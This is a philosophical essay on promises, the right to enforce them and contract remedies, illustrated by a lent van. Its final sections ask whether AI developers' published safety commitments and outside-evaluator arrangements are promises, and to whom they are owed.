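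When a great deal is at stake, the promise may hardly matter to whether force is justified. If Ana had promised to bring Ben his insulin and then refused to unlock the van it was in, he could break a window to get it. But he could probably do the same if a stranger's van contained the only insulin for miles, just as Feinberg's hiker could break into the cabin. His need would justify the force in both cases. The promise might make it fairer for Ana to bear the cost of the window, since she could have avoided the damage by keeping her word. This suggests that a promise by itself supports only light force, and that people who seem to be using serious force to hold someone to a promise usually have some other justification.

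Proportion also gives defenders of the enforceability thesis their best explanation of the lunch case. They could say that every right is enforceable, but that any force that got X to the restaurant would be out of proportion to a missed lunch. Y would then have an enforcement right that she could never properly use, and Gold's weak rights would be strong rights to things too minor to justify force.

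But Blustein, in an Ottawa Law Review article on self-defence, points out that proportion concerns *how much* force someone may use, which matters only once he may use some. So we need a case where force would do almost no harm. In the free version, suppose Ana is away for the weekend, doesn't need the van, and has left it unlocked with the key in the ignition. Ben could borrow it for the morning, fill the tank and return it before she got home. Nobody would get hurt, and his gain would far outweigh any inconvenience to her. If proportion were the only obstacle, he would be permitted to take the van.

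Setiya, who gives no weight to Ana's refusal, would see little wrong with Ben taking the van. But many people would probably say that he may not take her van when she has just refused to let him, even if she ought to have said yes. They might think him less of a thief than a stranger who did the same, and Ana a bit petty if she rang the police. If he had paid the £40, the same people would probably feel that he was only collecting what he was due. The harm is the same in both versions, so proportion can't explain the difference, but the distinction between weak and strong rights can.

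### How much of the dispute is about words

Patterson and Gold might agree that in the free version Ben may demand the van, complain and forgive, but may not take the van. They would then disagree only over whether to say that he has a right, and that seems a minor difference.

Valentini thinks disputes like this one arise because "claim-right" has two meanings. Sometimes it refers to a justification for giving somebody control over another person's duty, and sometimes to the control itself. She compares it to an imaginary word, "spife", that means both "knife" and "spoon", so anyone who asks for a spife may get the wrong one. When people say that children have a right to education, they usually mean that children's interests justify giving certain powers to somebody. The children don't hold these powers, since only parents, guardians or the state can insist on a school place.

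The control also takes several forms, including the powers to demand performance, enforce it, waive the duty and seek compensation. According to Valentini, these needn't go together. It may be inappropriate for anyone to waive the right not to be tortured, and some violations are too trivial for compensation. She doesn't use this point to separate demanding from enforcing, but it applies there too. "Ben has a right to the van" could mean that his interests justify some form of control over Ana's duty, or that he already has some form of control. Neither reading specifies which form, so neither implies that he may use force unless the definition already includes it.

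She considers three ways to respond. Philosophers could stop talking about claim-rights and name the particular power or interest they mean. They could keep the term for the whole family, as "cutlery" covers knives, forks and spoons. Or they could take her argument as a challenge and look for a definition that picks out a single moral position, though she doubts that they will find one. The first response works well in Ben's case. We can ask whether he may demand the van, let Ana off, claim the £50 or use the spare key, and we can answer each question without first settling on a theory of rights.

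Some of the disagreement survives this treatment. Setiya and Gold would probably give different advice to someone standing over the flowerpot in the free version, whatever terms they used. Kant's argument concludes that whoever infringes a right has no complaint against force that merely undoes the infringement, and whether this is true of Ana doesn't depend on word choice either.

When it is unclear whether Ben may use force, as when he has relied on the promise but paid nothing, the two views also disagree about who has to give a reason. If rights are enforceable by nature, he may use force unless Ana has a reason against it, such as the risk of a fight, whereas if Fichte and Gold are right, he needs a reason for it beyond the promise. The case of the unlocked van gives some support to Fichte and Gold, because Ana's only objection there is that the van is hers and she said no, and many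 people would find that enough.

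## Who may enforce, and what a court will order

Even if Ana's promise justifies some force, we still need to know who may use it. Suppose Ben has paid for the van, and somebody would be justified in fetching it from Ana's drive on Saturday morning. That might be Ben, Cara acting for him, a neighbour who has heard the story, or only an official with a court order.

### Locke's two rights

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke thought that people would have rights and be bound by their promises even in the state of nature, where there is no government. As Gold explains, Locke gave these people two separate rights against a wrongdoer. Anyone may punish a wrong, but the right to take reparation "belongs only to the injured party".

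So if Ana's refusal is a punishable wrong, Cara may punish her, but she can't collect compensation from Ana on her own account. Locke did allow others to help an injured person recover what he is due. If Ben asked her to, Cara could fetch the van and drive it to his flat, but she would be using his right and would have to stop if he changed his mind. Locke also thought a ruler may pardon an offender but can't cancel the compensation the offender owes the victim. Locke's division between punishment and compensation resembles Darwall's between representative and individual authority, except that Darwall lets everyone blame Ana and Locke lets everyone punish her.

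Locke admitted that some readers would find a universal right to punish very strange. Such a right seems to let the neighbour with the tow truck fine Ana over a quarrel between friends. Locke's remedy was government, because people are poor judges in their own cases and tend to punish too much. When they form a state, they give up both rights. In return, the state punishes offenders and gives injured people a way to get redress.

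### Why Kantians object to private enforcement

Locke thinks private enforcement is legitimate but dangerous, while Kantians think it is wrong even when it goes well. Suppose Ana sincerely remembers telling Ben on Monday that he could have the van unless she needed it, and Ben remembers no such condition. If he takes the van, he gets his way only because he got to the keys first. Ripstein, who defends Kant's position, calls private enforcement "ultimately the rule of the stronger" in a passage that Gold quotes. A court can settle the matter because it speaks for both of them, under a law that applies equally to both. Kant can therefore hold that Ben's right implies an authorization to use coercion, but that Ben may not use it himself.

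In the original story, Ana admits that she promised, so nobody disputes what happened. Ripstein could reply that somebody still has to judge whether she has an excuse and how much force the matter justifies, and that Ben has no more right to judge this than she does. That is a good reply where there are courts, but where there are none, it implies that the woman in Gold's example can't rightfully take the table she earned by working on a man's house until she has helped set up a court, which is a lot to require of her.

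Modern states also permit some self-help. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, model legislation that American states have adopted, a lender can repossess a defaulting borrower's car without going to court first. Gold suggests that such rules could be a problem for anyone who thinks private law exists to prevent private enforcement. A Kantian might reply that the lender acts under public rules, must avoid a breach of the peace, and must answer to a court if he takes the wrong car.

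Urgency can extend the permission to enforce to bystanders. Gold thinks a bystander may tackle a thief who is running off with someone else's bag. Kantians can accept this too, because no official is there to do it. Ben's case seems less urgent. The courts are shut on Friday night and he needs the van at nine, but Ana will be at the same address on Monday and can be made to pay, whereas a thief who gets away may never be found. The bystander has also seen the theft herself, while the neighbour with the tow truck has only Ben's word for what Ana promised.

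### Why only Ben can sue

The state forbids most self-help and instead gives Ben a private right of action, which is a legal power to sue the person who wronged him. If he doesn't use it, no official will pursue Ana for him. If Cara sues in her own name because she lost a deposit, a judge will normally dismiss the case, even if everything she says is true. Legal theorists disagree about why only Ben should have this power.

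Corrective justice theorists, such as Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman, hold that private law makes wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause. This explains why Ana pays Ben and not the treasury, and why the sum usually matches what he lost. It is less clear why Ben should have to start the case. If the aim were only to correct wrongs, officials could act without being asked, as prosecutors do with crimes. Ripstein replies that a state that collected compensation automatically would encroach on Ben's rights, because part of having a right is deciding whether to insist on it. That seems correct, but it explains Ben's position by his control over the claim rather than by the need for correction.

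Benjamin Zipursky and John Goldberg begin with the lawsuit. On their theory of civil recourse, a person who has been wronged is entitled to act against the wrongdoer. Because the state forbids him to take revenge, it owes him a civilised alternative. Zipursky traces the entitlement to "the affront of being wronged by another", not to the loss. So Cara can't sue over her deposit even if Ana could have foreseen the loss, because on the usual view Ana didn't wrong her.

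Critics such as John Finnis object that this theory dignifies the urge to get even. Gold adds that it doesn't explain why courts so regularly award the exact amount of the loss. Zipursky answers that recourse, like self-defence, must be proportionate, so a plaintiff may not normally take more than he needs to be restored to his earlier position. But it isn't obvious why satisfaction for an affront should equal the price of a replacement van. The theory also doesn't easily explain lawsuits to recover money paid by mistake, where nobody has affronted the plaintiff and she probably just wants her money back.

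On Gold's own theory, a lawsuit replaces the force that a person could rightfully have used if there were no courts. Ben can sue and Cara can't because only Ben could rightfully have taken the van. The theory also accounts for injunctions, which are court orders that prevent a wrong before it happens. There is nothing yet to correct, but people may also defend themselves before they are harmed. Punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish, don't fit the theory, and Gold treats them as a special case.

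Gold's account covers more of the law than the other two theories do, but it partly replaces the original question with another, which is why only Ben could have taken the van. Locke would answer that only Ben had a right to reparation, while Ripstein would deny that even Ben could have taken it. Gold says that he is using common moral opinions to interpret the law, not proving that those opinions are true. If Ripstein is right, there was never a right of self-help for the lawsuit to replace.

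Legislatures can also give the power to sue to people who haven't been wronged. In a qui tam action, a private person sues on the government's behalf and usually keeps a share of what she recovers. Gold accepts that such lawsuits may be legitimate, but he thinks they need a different justification, since the person suing isn't enforcing a right of her own.

### Laws without coercion

Most of these writers assume that where the law rightly imposes a duty, somebody may rightly enforce it. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, argues instead that a government may be entitled to make a law but not to enforce it by coercion.

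He imagines a society of people who reason well about morality, want to treat each other justly and never suffer from weakness of will. They would still need property rules, because good intentions aren't enough to settle where one garden ends and the next begins. So a deliberative body publishes a code and revises it when people raise objections. Most people follow the code, and nobody uses threats to enforce it. Someone who would do better under different rules still ought to comply, because the rules they prefer would put somebody else at a disadvantage.

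Is this code really law, or only good advice? Hughes points out that if people ought to follow safety guidelines, this is because of what safety requires, whether or not anybody has published them. The property code is different because it changes what people owe each other, including which acts count as theft. In his view, a society has a legal system if three things are true:

1. Its legislative and judicial bodies make rules about a matter that every effective government regulates, such as property.
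2. The rules morally bind everyone in a territory.
3. They bind people partly because those bodies made them.

He offers these as sufficient conditions, not as a definition of law, and none of them mentions force.

In actual societies, some people break laws without justification. Hughes thinks that even then, the entitlement to coerce doesn't follow automatically. It depends on how far people would comply without coercion, what effects coercion would have, and whether dealing with the violations is worth the risk of injuring innocent people, which any system of enforcement brings. The entitlement can therefore differ from one law to another and change as a society changes.

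The distinction resembles the one between demanding the van and taking it. A legislature could declare that people must keep even their free promises to friends, and the law might be legitimate even though it would be wrong to send officers to Ana's house to enforce it. Similarly, the legal scholar Lawrence Sager observed that the law binds the justices of the United States Supreme Court when they decide cases, although nobody penalises them for failing to follow it. The risk to innocent people is also serious, because promises between friends seldom leave any record. If courts enforced all of them, they would sometimes force people to keep promises they never made.

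### Which promises courts enforce

Courts in England and America don't enforce most promises between friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) lists the usual requirements for a contract: an offer, an acceptance and consideration. Consideration is something the promisor seeks, and the promisee gives, in exchange for the promise. Ana asked for nothing, so her original promise isn't a contract. If Ben had promised her money for the use of the van, each promise would be consideration for the other, and both would bind from Monday even if he hadn't yet paid.

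Courts judge an offer by what it would reasonably lead the other person to believe, so Ana can't escape liability by proving that she never meant it. Liability is also strict, so if she takes all reasonable care over her bookings and still promises the van to two people for the same morning, she is liable to whichever of them goes without it.

Reliance can sometimes take the place of consideration, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, says that a promise may bind without any bargain if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Ben might meet these conditions if he turned down another van because he was counting on Ana's, although a judge could well decide that a favour between friends doesn't justify enforcement.

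American courts at first used promissory estoppel mainly to enforce bargains that had failed on a technicality. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin court went further and held a supermarket chain liable for assurances it had given a would-be franchisee during negotiations, although the two sides had never completed an agreement. The legal scholar Grant Gilmore called the doctrine "anti-contract", because it imposes obligations that nobody chose to take on. Murphy would presumably welcome it, since he thinks a promisee's own moral claim comes from reliance.

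Gold reads the requirement of consideration as a rough legal version of his distinction between strong rights, which justify force, and weak ones, which don't. On this reading, courts have a moral reason not to enforce a promise Ana made for nothing in return, beyond the expense of hearing the case. Their refusal doesn't imply that she was free to break it.

### What Ben can recover

Now suppose that Ana and Ben live in the United States and that he paid her $200 on Monday for the use of the van. On Friday she refuses to lend it and keeps the money. The only other van he can find costs $350, and he hires it. A court has several remedies to choose from:

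| Remedy | What it is meant to give Ben | What Ana must do |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | What he gave her | Return $200 |
| Expectation damages | The position he would be in if she had kept the contract | Pay $350 |
| Specific performance | What she promised | Lend him the van |

Restitution leaves Ben $150 worse off than if Ana had kept her word, because he still has to pay $350 for a van that should have cost him $200. With expectation damages, he pays out $550 and receives $350, so he gets the use of a van for $200, as he bargained for.

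A court could also try to put Ben where he would have been if Ana had never made the promise. Suppose he turned down another van at $300 because he relied on it. Without the promise he would have spent $300, but he spent $550, so his reliance loss is $250. If the van he turned down had cost $200, his reliance loss would be $350, the same as his expectation damages. Lon Fuller and William Perdue pointed out in 1936 that when there are plenty of similar offers, a person who relies on one gives up another that is just as good, so the two measures come to the same sum.

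Expectation damages are the usual award, but they have limits. Ben has to mitigate, which means taking reasonable steps to keep his loss down. If he could easily have hired a suitable van for $280 on Friday night but took the one at $350 out of annoyance, he recovers only $280. He also can't recover losses that Ana had no reason to foresee when they made the contract, a rule that goes back to the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). If he never told Ana that he was going to deliver a piano on Saturday to a buyer who had offered double for it, he probably can't recover the lost profit.

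Courts usually order specific performance only when money wouldn't be an adequate substitute, as with a house or a particular painting. One van is much like another, so Ben would probably get money. Even if a court would order Ana to lend him hers, he would need the order before nine on Saturday.

### Whether Ana may simply pay

If courts normally make Ana pay rather than perform, perhaps Ben's right was only to the van or $350, not to the van itself. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes seemed to say so in 1897, when he wrote that a duty to keep a contract "means a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". On that view, Ana has done nothing wrong as long as she pays.

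Holmes drew on an English case of 1616, *Bromage v. Genning*, in which a man wanted the court to order the grant of a lease he had been promised. Edward Coke, the chief justice, said that such an order would defeat the promisor's intention, which was to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. The court also worried that if the promisor refused to obey, it could only imprison him. Only Coke's reason supports Holmes. The worry about prison suggests that the promisor had promised the lease itself, but that forcing him to grant it might do more harm than good.

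Brooks argues in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* that Holmes's readers have confused the power to break a duty and take the consequences, which anyone has, with a right to do so. Someone who must perform or go to prison also has a choice, but nobody thinks he is entitled to choose prison and leave the other party with nothing. Similarly, a driver who parks in front of a fire station and pays the fine hasn't bought the right to park there. Holmes himself was describing how the law looks to a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. In 1872 he had written that a person has no legal duty to do something if the law means to let her avoid it by paying a fixed price.

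Some economists defend Ana's freedom to pay on the ground that it puts things to their best use. Suppose a film crew offers her $600 for the van on Saturday. If she accepts and pays Ben his $350, she is $250 better off than if she had lent him the van, and he is no worse off. This is called an efficient breach. But Brooks shows that the result for the van would be the same if the choice were Ben's. If he could choose between having the van and receiving whatever Ana would give up by lending it to him, here $600, he would take the money, hire another van for $350 and keep the extra $250. The film crew would still get Ana's van. If the crew had offered only $300, Ben would insist on the van, which would also be the efficient outcome. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine whether the choice belongs to Ana or to Ben.

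The usual award of money means that Ben can't normally use a court to get the van, but it doesn't show that Ana is entitled to keep it. There is also no general rule against compelling performance. Courts compel it when money would be an inadequate remedy, and an award of money is itself a form of compulsion. If Ana ignores the judgment, officers may seize and sell some of her property to pay Ben, possibly including the van that the court wouldn't order her to lend for a morning.

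### Shiffrin's complaint

In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that the rules on damages should trouble anyone who takes promises seriously, because contract law requires less of promisors than morality does, and more of promisees. On her view, Ana morally ought to lend the van, and paying Ben instead doesn't keep her promise. Shiffrin also finds it distasteful that Ben has to look for a substitute when Ana, who caused the trouble, could find one for him.

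She thinks decent people should be able to accept the reasons behind the law without giving up their own principles, though she doesn't want the law to enforce every moral duty. She objects that if courts award money to encourage profitable breaches, people who believe in keeping promises have to live under rules whose purpose they reject.

Gold replies that she should compare the law with what Ben may force Ana to do, not with what Ana ought to do. A man who has promised to build a woman a house ought to build it, but she may not force him to, and a court would give her only money. On this view, the law matches the morality of enforcement, although it requires less than the morality of promising.

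This reply works for building houses, and it would work for driving if Ana had agreed to drive. It works less well for the table, because Gold thinks the promisee may take the table she earned even if the promisor objects. A court would probably give her only the price of an ordinary table, since she could buy another. In Gold's main example, then, the law gives the promisee less than he thinks morality lets her take. The reply also depends on why judges prefer to award money. If they want to avoid forcing people into burdensome service, Shiffrin has much less to object to, but if they want to encourage efficient breach, her objection stands.

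Gold's reply doesn't deal with mitigation either. Cornell (2015) suggests a way to do so in *The Puzzle of the Beneficiary's Bargain*. He thinks contract law is about who may complain of a broken promise, and of what. Ana had a duty to lend the van, but Ben can't reasonably complain of a loss that he could have avoided with a phone call. This makes the mitigation rule look less like a chore imposed on the victim, but it doesn't quite answer Shiffrin, who could ask why Ben should have to make the call.

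### Suing on a promise made to someone else

So far, the promisee has been the one who sues. But suppose Cara pays Ana $200 to lend Ben the van as a surprise. Cara is the promisee, and Ben is what lawyers call a third-party beneficiary. If Ana keeps the van at home, may Ben sue?

Roman law generally did not let people sue on a promise made to someone else for their benefit, and English courts changed their position more than once. They let a beneficiary sue in 1677, but in 1861 they refused to let a bridegroom sue on an agreement between his father and the bride's. Parliament gave beneficiaries a general right to sue only in 1999. In America the turning point was *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859). Holly, who owed Lawrence money, lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay Lawrence the same sum the next day. Fox didn't pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him. Two judges dissented, one arguing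 that Lawrence had had nothing to do with the promise.

The same court extended the rule to gifts in *Seaver v. Ransom* (1918). A dying woman wanted to leave her house to her niece, but her will left it to her husband for his lifetime. So that she wouldn't have to make a new will, he promised to leave the niece money in his own. He never did, and the court let the niece sue his estate. American courts now ask whether the parties intended to benefit the person who is suing. Ben would qualify, but his old landlord, who only hoped to have the flat empty by Saturday, would not. The law would therefore give Ben a right to enforce the promise, whereas Gilbert's theory would treat him as a bystander because he took no part in making it.

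Cornell argues that this rule conflicts with others. In his example, a woman hires a taxi driver to fetch her parents from the airport, and the driver then makes a separate contract with the parents, who also agree to pay him for the ride. Have they got anything for their money? He finds that four familiar ideas can't all be true:

1. The driver's promise to the parents is consideration for their fee, because it creates a duty to someone new.
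2. The parents have a right to the ride if and only if the driver owes it to them.
3. The parents already have a right to the ride, as beneficiaries of their daughter's contract.
4. If someone already owes you a thing, his promise to provide it isn't consideration. Without this rule, a builder could stop halfway through a job and demand more money to finish it.

American courts have reached different results on whether a promise to do what one already owes under a contract with someone else is good consideration. In *Johnson v. SEACOR Marine Corp.* (2005), oil companies had hired a shipping firm to ferry a contractor's workers to offshore rigs. The firm wouldn't take them until the contractor signed an agreement protecting the firm from liability, and the court held that the firm's promise to carry the workers was good consideration. In a 1986 case, by contrast, a builder had agreed with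 one company to issue cheques payable jointly to that company and its supplier, Youngstown Welding. Wording on the back of the cheques said that by endorsing them the supplier gave up certain claims. The court held that the supplier had received nothing in return, because the builder already owed the supplier payment in that form.

Cornell resolves the conflict by rejecting the third idea. The daughter holds the right to the ride, because she can cancel it. If the driver doesn't turn up, her parents may resent it, complain and sue, even though they had no right to the ride. He thinks a person can be wronged by the breach of a duty owed to somebody else, as he also argued about the eavesdropper who acts on a lie. The parents' own contract then gives them something new, a ride that their daughter can't call off.

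He then asks why promisees should be any different. Courts give beneficiaries much the same remedies as promisees, so if beneficiaries can sue without a legal right to performance, perhaps promisees have no such right either. On this view, Ben's right to the van would be purely moral, and the law would only add a way for him to complain and be compensated when Ana violated it. The *Restatement* gives this view some support, since it describes the traditional aim of contract remedies as compensating promisees rather than compelling promisors to perform.

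But the *Restatement* also says that a promisor has a duty to the intended beneficiary, and it lets both beneficiaries and promisees seek specific performance where appropriate. If a court orders Ana on Friday to hand over the van at nine the next morning, she hasn't yet failed to deliver it, so there is no loss to compensate. It is more natural to say the court is enforcing Ben's right to the van.

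The taxi puzzle may have a less drastic solution. Under the *Restatement*, the daughter and the driver can normally change or cancel their contract until the parents sue on it, agree to it at the request of either party, or act in reliance on it. Before then, the parents have no secure claim to the ride, so a promise made directly to them is worth paying for. Once they have relied on the contract by letting the last bus go, their daughter can no longer simply cancel it. If the driver then demands a second fee from the parents, he is charging them for a ride he already owes them.

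## Whether a developer's published commitment is a promise, and to whom

Ana made her promise to Ben, and the taxi driver in Cornell's example made his to a customer. When an AI developer publishes a safety policy, it is much harder to say to whom, if anyone, it has made a promise. If the policy is a promise, somebody has a claim that the company follow it, and can hold the company to it or release it from the obligation. If the policy only describes the company's plans, people may think a change unwise, but none of them can complain that the company broke its word to them.

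Suppose that Ana, instead of talking to Ben, had pinned a card to the noticeboard in the village hall, saying that she lends her van to people who are moving house. Ben reads it. Four tests help to decide whether she has promised him the van:

1. **Addressee.** Did she direct the statement to him, or at least to a group that includes him?
2. **Uptake.** Did he receive and accept it?
3. **Definite content.** Can anyone tell what would count as breaking it?
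4. **Release.** Does somebody other than Ana hold the power to cancel her duty?

Without an addressee, Ana would have nobody to wrong, and without definite content she could never clearly fail. Uptake is more controversial, since Salice and Massin think some promises bind without it. Companies have the most trouble with the test of release, because they usually write their own policies and keep the right to rewrite them.

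### An advertisement in the Boston Globe

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) treats promising as one way of giving one's word. A person gives you her word that something is true if and only if she asserts it to you, she thereby invites you to rely on it, and you receive and accept the invitation. An idle remark in the park about how often someone mows the grass doesn't count, because the speaker isn't inviting anyone to rely on it.

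Thomson imagines advertising in the Boston Globe that she will go to bed before midnight every night in October, and inviting everyone in the Boston area to rely on this. Some people won't see the advertisement, and others will wonder why they should care when she goes to bed. She thinks she hasn't given Bostonians her word, because they haven't accepted her invitation.

Accepting an invitation to rely on something is different from caring about it or acting on it. If Thomson rings you to swear that she will eat her spinach tonight and you say "fine" out of politeness, she has to eat it. But if you tell her that you don't believe her, she has not given you her word, however much you care. So a critic who never believed an AI company's safety policy may be right that the company behaved badly in dropping it, but on Thomson's account the company didn't break its word to him.

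Thomson also disagrees with conventionalists such as Murphy. She thinks two people could make the first promise ever made in their society, as long as one could convey the invitation and the other could accept it. If so, a company can't excuse itself merely because its industry has no settled practice of keeping such commitments.

### Letting oneself off

The reasoning behind the test of release goes back to Part II of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. He thought that nobody can be bound only to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". If Ana's card adds that she may change its terms whenever she likes, her position looks much like the sovereign's.

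Hobbes goes a little too far in holding that someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already, because the sovereign still has to repeal the law first. Similarly, if Ana can change her terms only by pinning up a new card, Ben can object to her turning him away on Saturday morning with the old card still on the board, but not to her putting up a new one in good time. Her policy therefore limits her a little more than a private decision like Sophia's would.

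### The smoke ball

The best-known legal case about a promise to the public is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1892. The company sold the smoke ball, a device for inhaling a remedy against influenza. It advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and sued for the money.

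The company argued that the advertisement was a mere puff, that it addressed nobody in particular, and that Mrs Carlill had never told the company that she accepted. It lost on each point. Lord Justice Lindley thought the deposit showed that the company meant what it said. Lord Justice Bowen explained that the company had made an offer to all the world, which became a contract with anyone who came forward and met the condition. Mrs Carlill did not have to announce her acceptance first. Someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog wants people to start looking for it, not to write to say that they accept.

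The company also argued that the promise was too vague because the advertisement didn't specify how long the protection would last. Lindley replied that there were two or three reasonable ways to read it, and that Mrs Carlill would win on any of them, since she was still using the ball when she fell ill. Bowen addressed the objection that nobody would seriously make such an extravagant promise. He said that a company probably makes extravagant promises because it pays to, and that their extravagance is no reason to release the company from them.

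Thomson and the company both invited the public to rely on their advertisements, but the company also asked readers to do something, and Mrs Carlill did it. A developer that publishes a safety policy usually asks nothing of its readers. Someone who reads the policy and feels reassured is in much the same position as a Bostonian who reads that Thomson will be in bed by midnight. A customer who chooses a developer because of its policy is closer to Mrs Carlill, at least if the developer used the policy to attract customers. Bowen added that such an offer stands until the company retracts it. The company may retract it for people who have not yet acted, but not for those who have met the condition.

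### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, such as having outside experts test their models before release. According to *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others later joined a second round, with many similar commitments. The Biden administration negotiated both rounds, so it clearly asked for the commitments and accepted them. The companies in the first round said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. That gave the commitments an end point the companies didn't control, although stating an intention is weaker than promising.

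At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made further commitments. They said they would publish frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but much harder to say what would break the second commitment, because each company set its own limits and could comply by setting them high.

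The governments involved are the most plausible promisees, since they asked for the commitments and received them, and it is natural to think that they accepted them on behalf of people who might be harmed rather than for themselves. If a British minister had told one of the companies not to bother with its framework, few people elsewhere would have thought that this released the company from its commitment. A guardian similarly controls a child's claims on the child's behalf, and abuses that position by giving them away for nothing.

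A change of government doesn't cancel a promise made to it, just as a firm's debtors still have to pay when it appoints a new manager. But the new government may choose not to insist on performance. The administration that negotiated the White House commitments left office in January 2025.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 without negotiating it with anyone. The policy required the company to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable, and in it Anthropic pledged to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

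The original pledge has no obvious promisee. No government had asked for it. Rival developers would have been glad to see Anthropic pause, but Anthropic had hardly invited them to plan on one. Customers could read the policy, but most were buying a product and probably never did.

Employees have a better case. Suppose an engineer worried about the risks accepts a job at Anthropic only after a recruiter tells her that the company will pause if its safeguards fall behind. The recruiter has addressed her, invited her to rely on the pledge and seen her do so. If he was entitled to speak for the company, she has a claim that someone who only read the policy online does not.

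The policy also did not clearly pass the test of release, because Anthropic's own board could amend it from the first version onward. Developers have good reasons for keeping this power. They write their policies before they know what later models will be able to do or which tests will be informative, and a company that could never revise its rules might have to keep useless precautions and leave out necessary ones. A pause by one careful company may also achieve little if less careful competitors carry on. If lawyers expected every published policy to bind the company forever, they would presumably advise it to publish as little as possible.

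Critics can accept all this and still object to the change. New evidence about testing is a reason to change the tests, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic should drop the commitment to pause. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If Anthropic had wanted an exception for competitors, it could have included one from the start. On Monday Ana could have said, "You can have the van unless somebody offers me money for it," and Ben would have known to keep looking. If she adds the condition on Friday, after the film crew has rung, he has good reason to feel that she has changed the bargain.

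Thomson's account helps to explain what a company owes people when it revises a policy. She imagines telling a stranger hurrying to catch the 10:30 train that it is ten o'clock, and then noticing on the town clock that it is 10:23. If he is still in sight, she has to shout or run after him, though she needn't go to immense lengths. In other cases, she thinks, the person who gave her word must also compensate anyone who lost something by relying on it. By publishing a new version before the question of a pause arose, a company at least gives the kind of warning that Thomson requires. But a warning doesn't cancel an existing claim, so Ana still owed Ben the van after she warned him on Friday.

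The critics seem right that Anthropic could not release itself from its promise to the engineer by amending a document. For everyone else, the developers have the stronger argument about what the policy was. Most readers could demand only that Anthropic follow the current version until it published another, which is a real commitment but much smaller than a promise to pause.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the new exception applied. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on how fast its research is going, and it keeps much of the evidence confidential. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study the question, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

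Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but he thought the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up too. He added that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even this was closer to an announcement of a decision than to a promise.

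### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do likewise.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges look parallel rather than joint. Two people who each decide to dance have not yet made what Gilbert calls a joint commitment to dance together. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic made its commitment on its own, so it would have been committed even if Altman had said nothing. The two companies then made separate arrangements, a month apart and on different terms. If Anthropic sent its evaluators home tomorrow, nobody would think OpenAI's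 pledge had lapsed as a result.

Altman might still have made a promise *to* Amodei. If Ben asks a room full of friends whether anyone will lend him a van and Ana says "I will", he hardly needs to accept, because he asked. Similarly, Amodei had called for other companies to do this, and Altman said his would. But if Anthropic were the promisee, it could release OpenAI from the promise. Suppose Amodei told Altman privately not to worry about the evaluators. The researchers who criticise OpenAI's programme surely wouldn't withdraw their criticism, because they treat the pledge as something OpenAI owes to a wider public.

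Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who report their conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks.

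OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI differ in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | Six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope |
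| Talking to employees | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | If employees outside a pre-approved list get in touch, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

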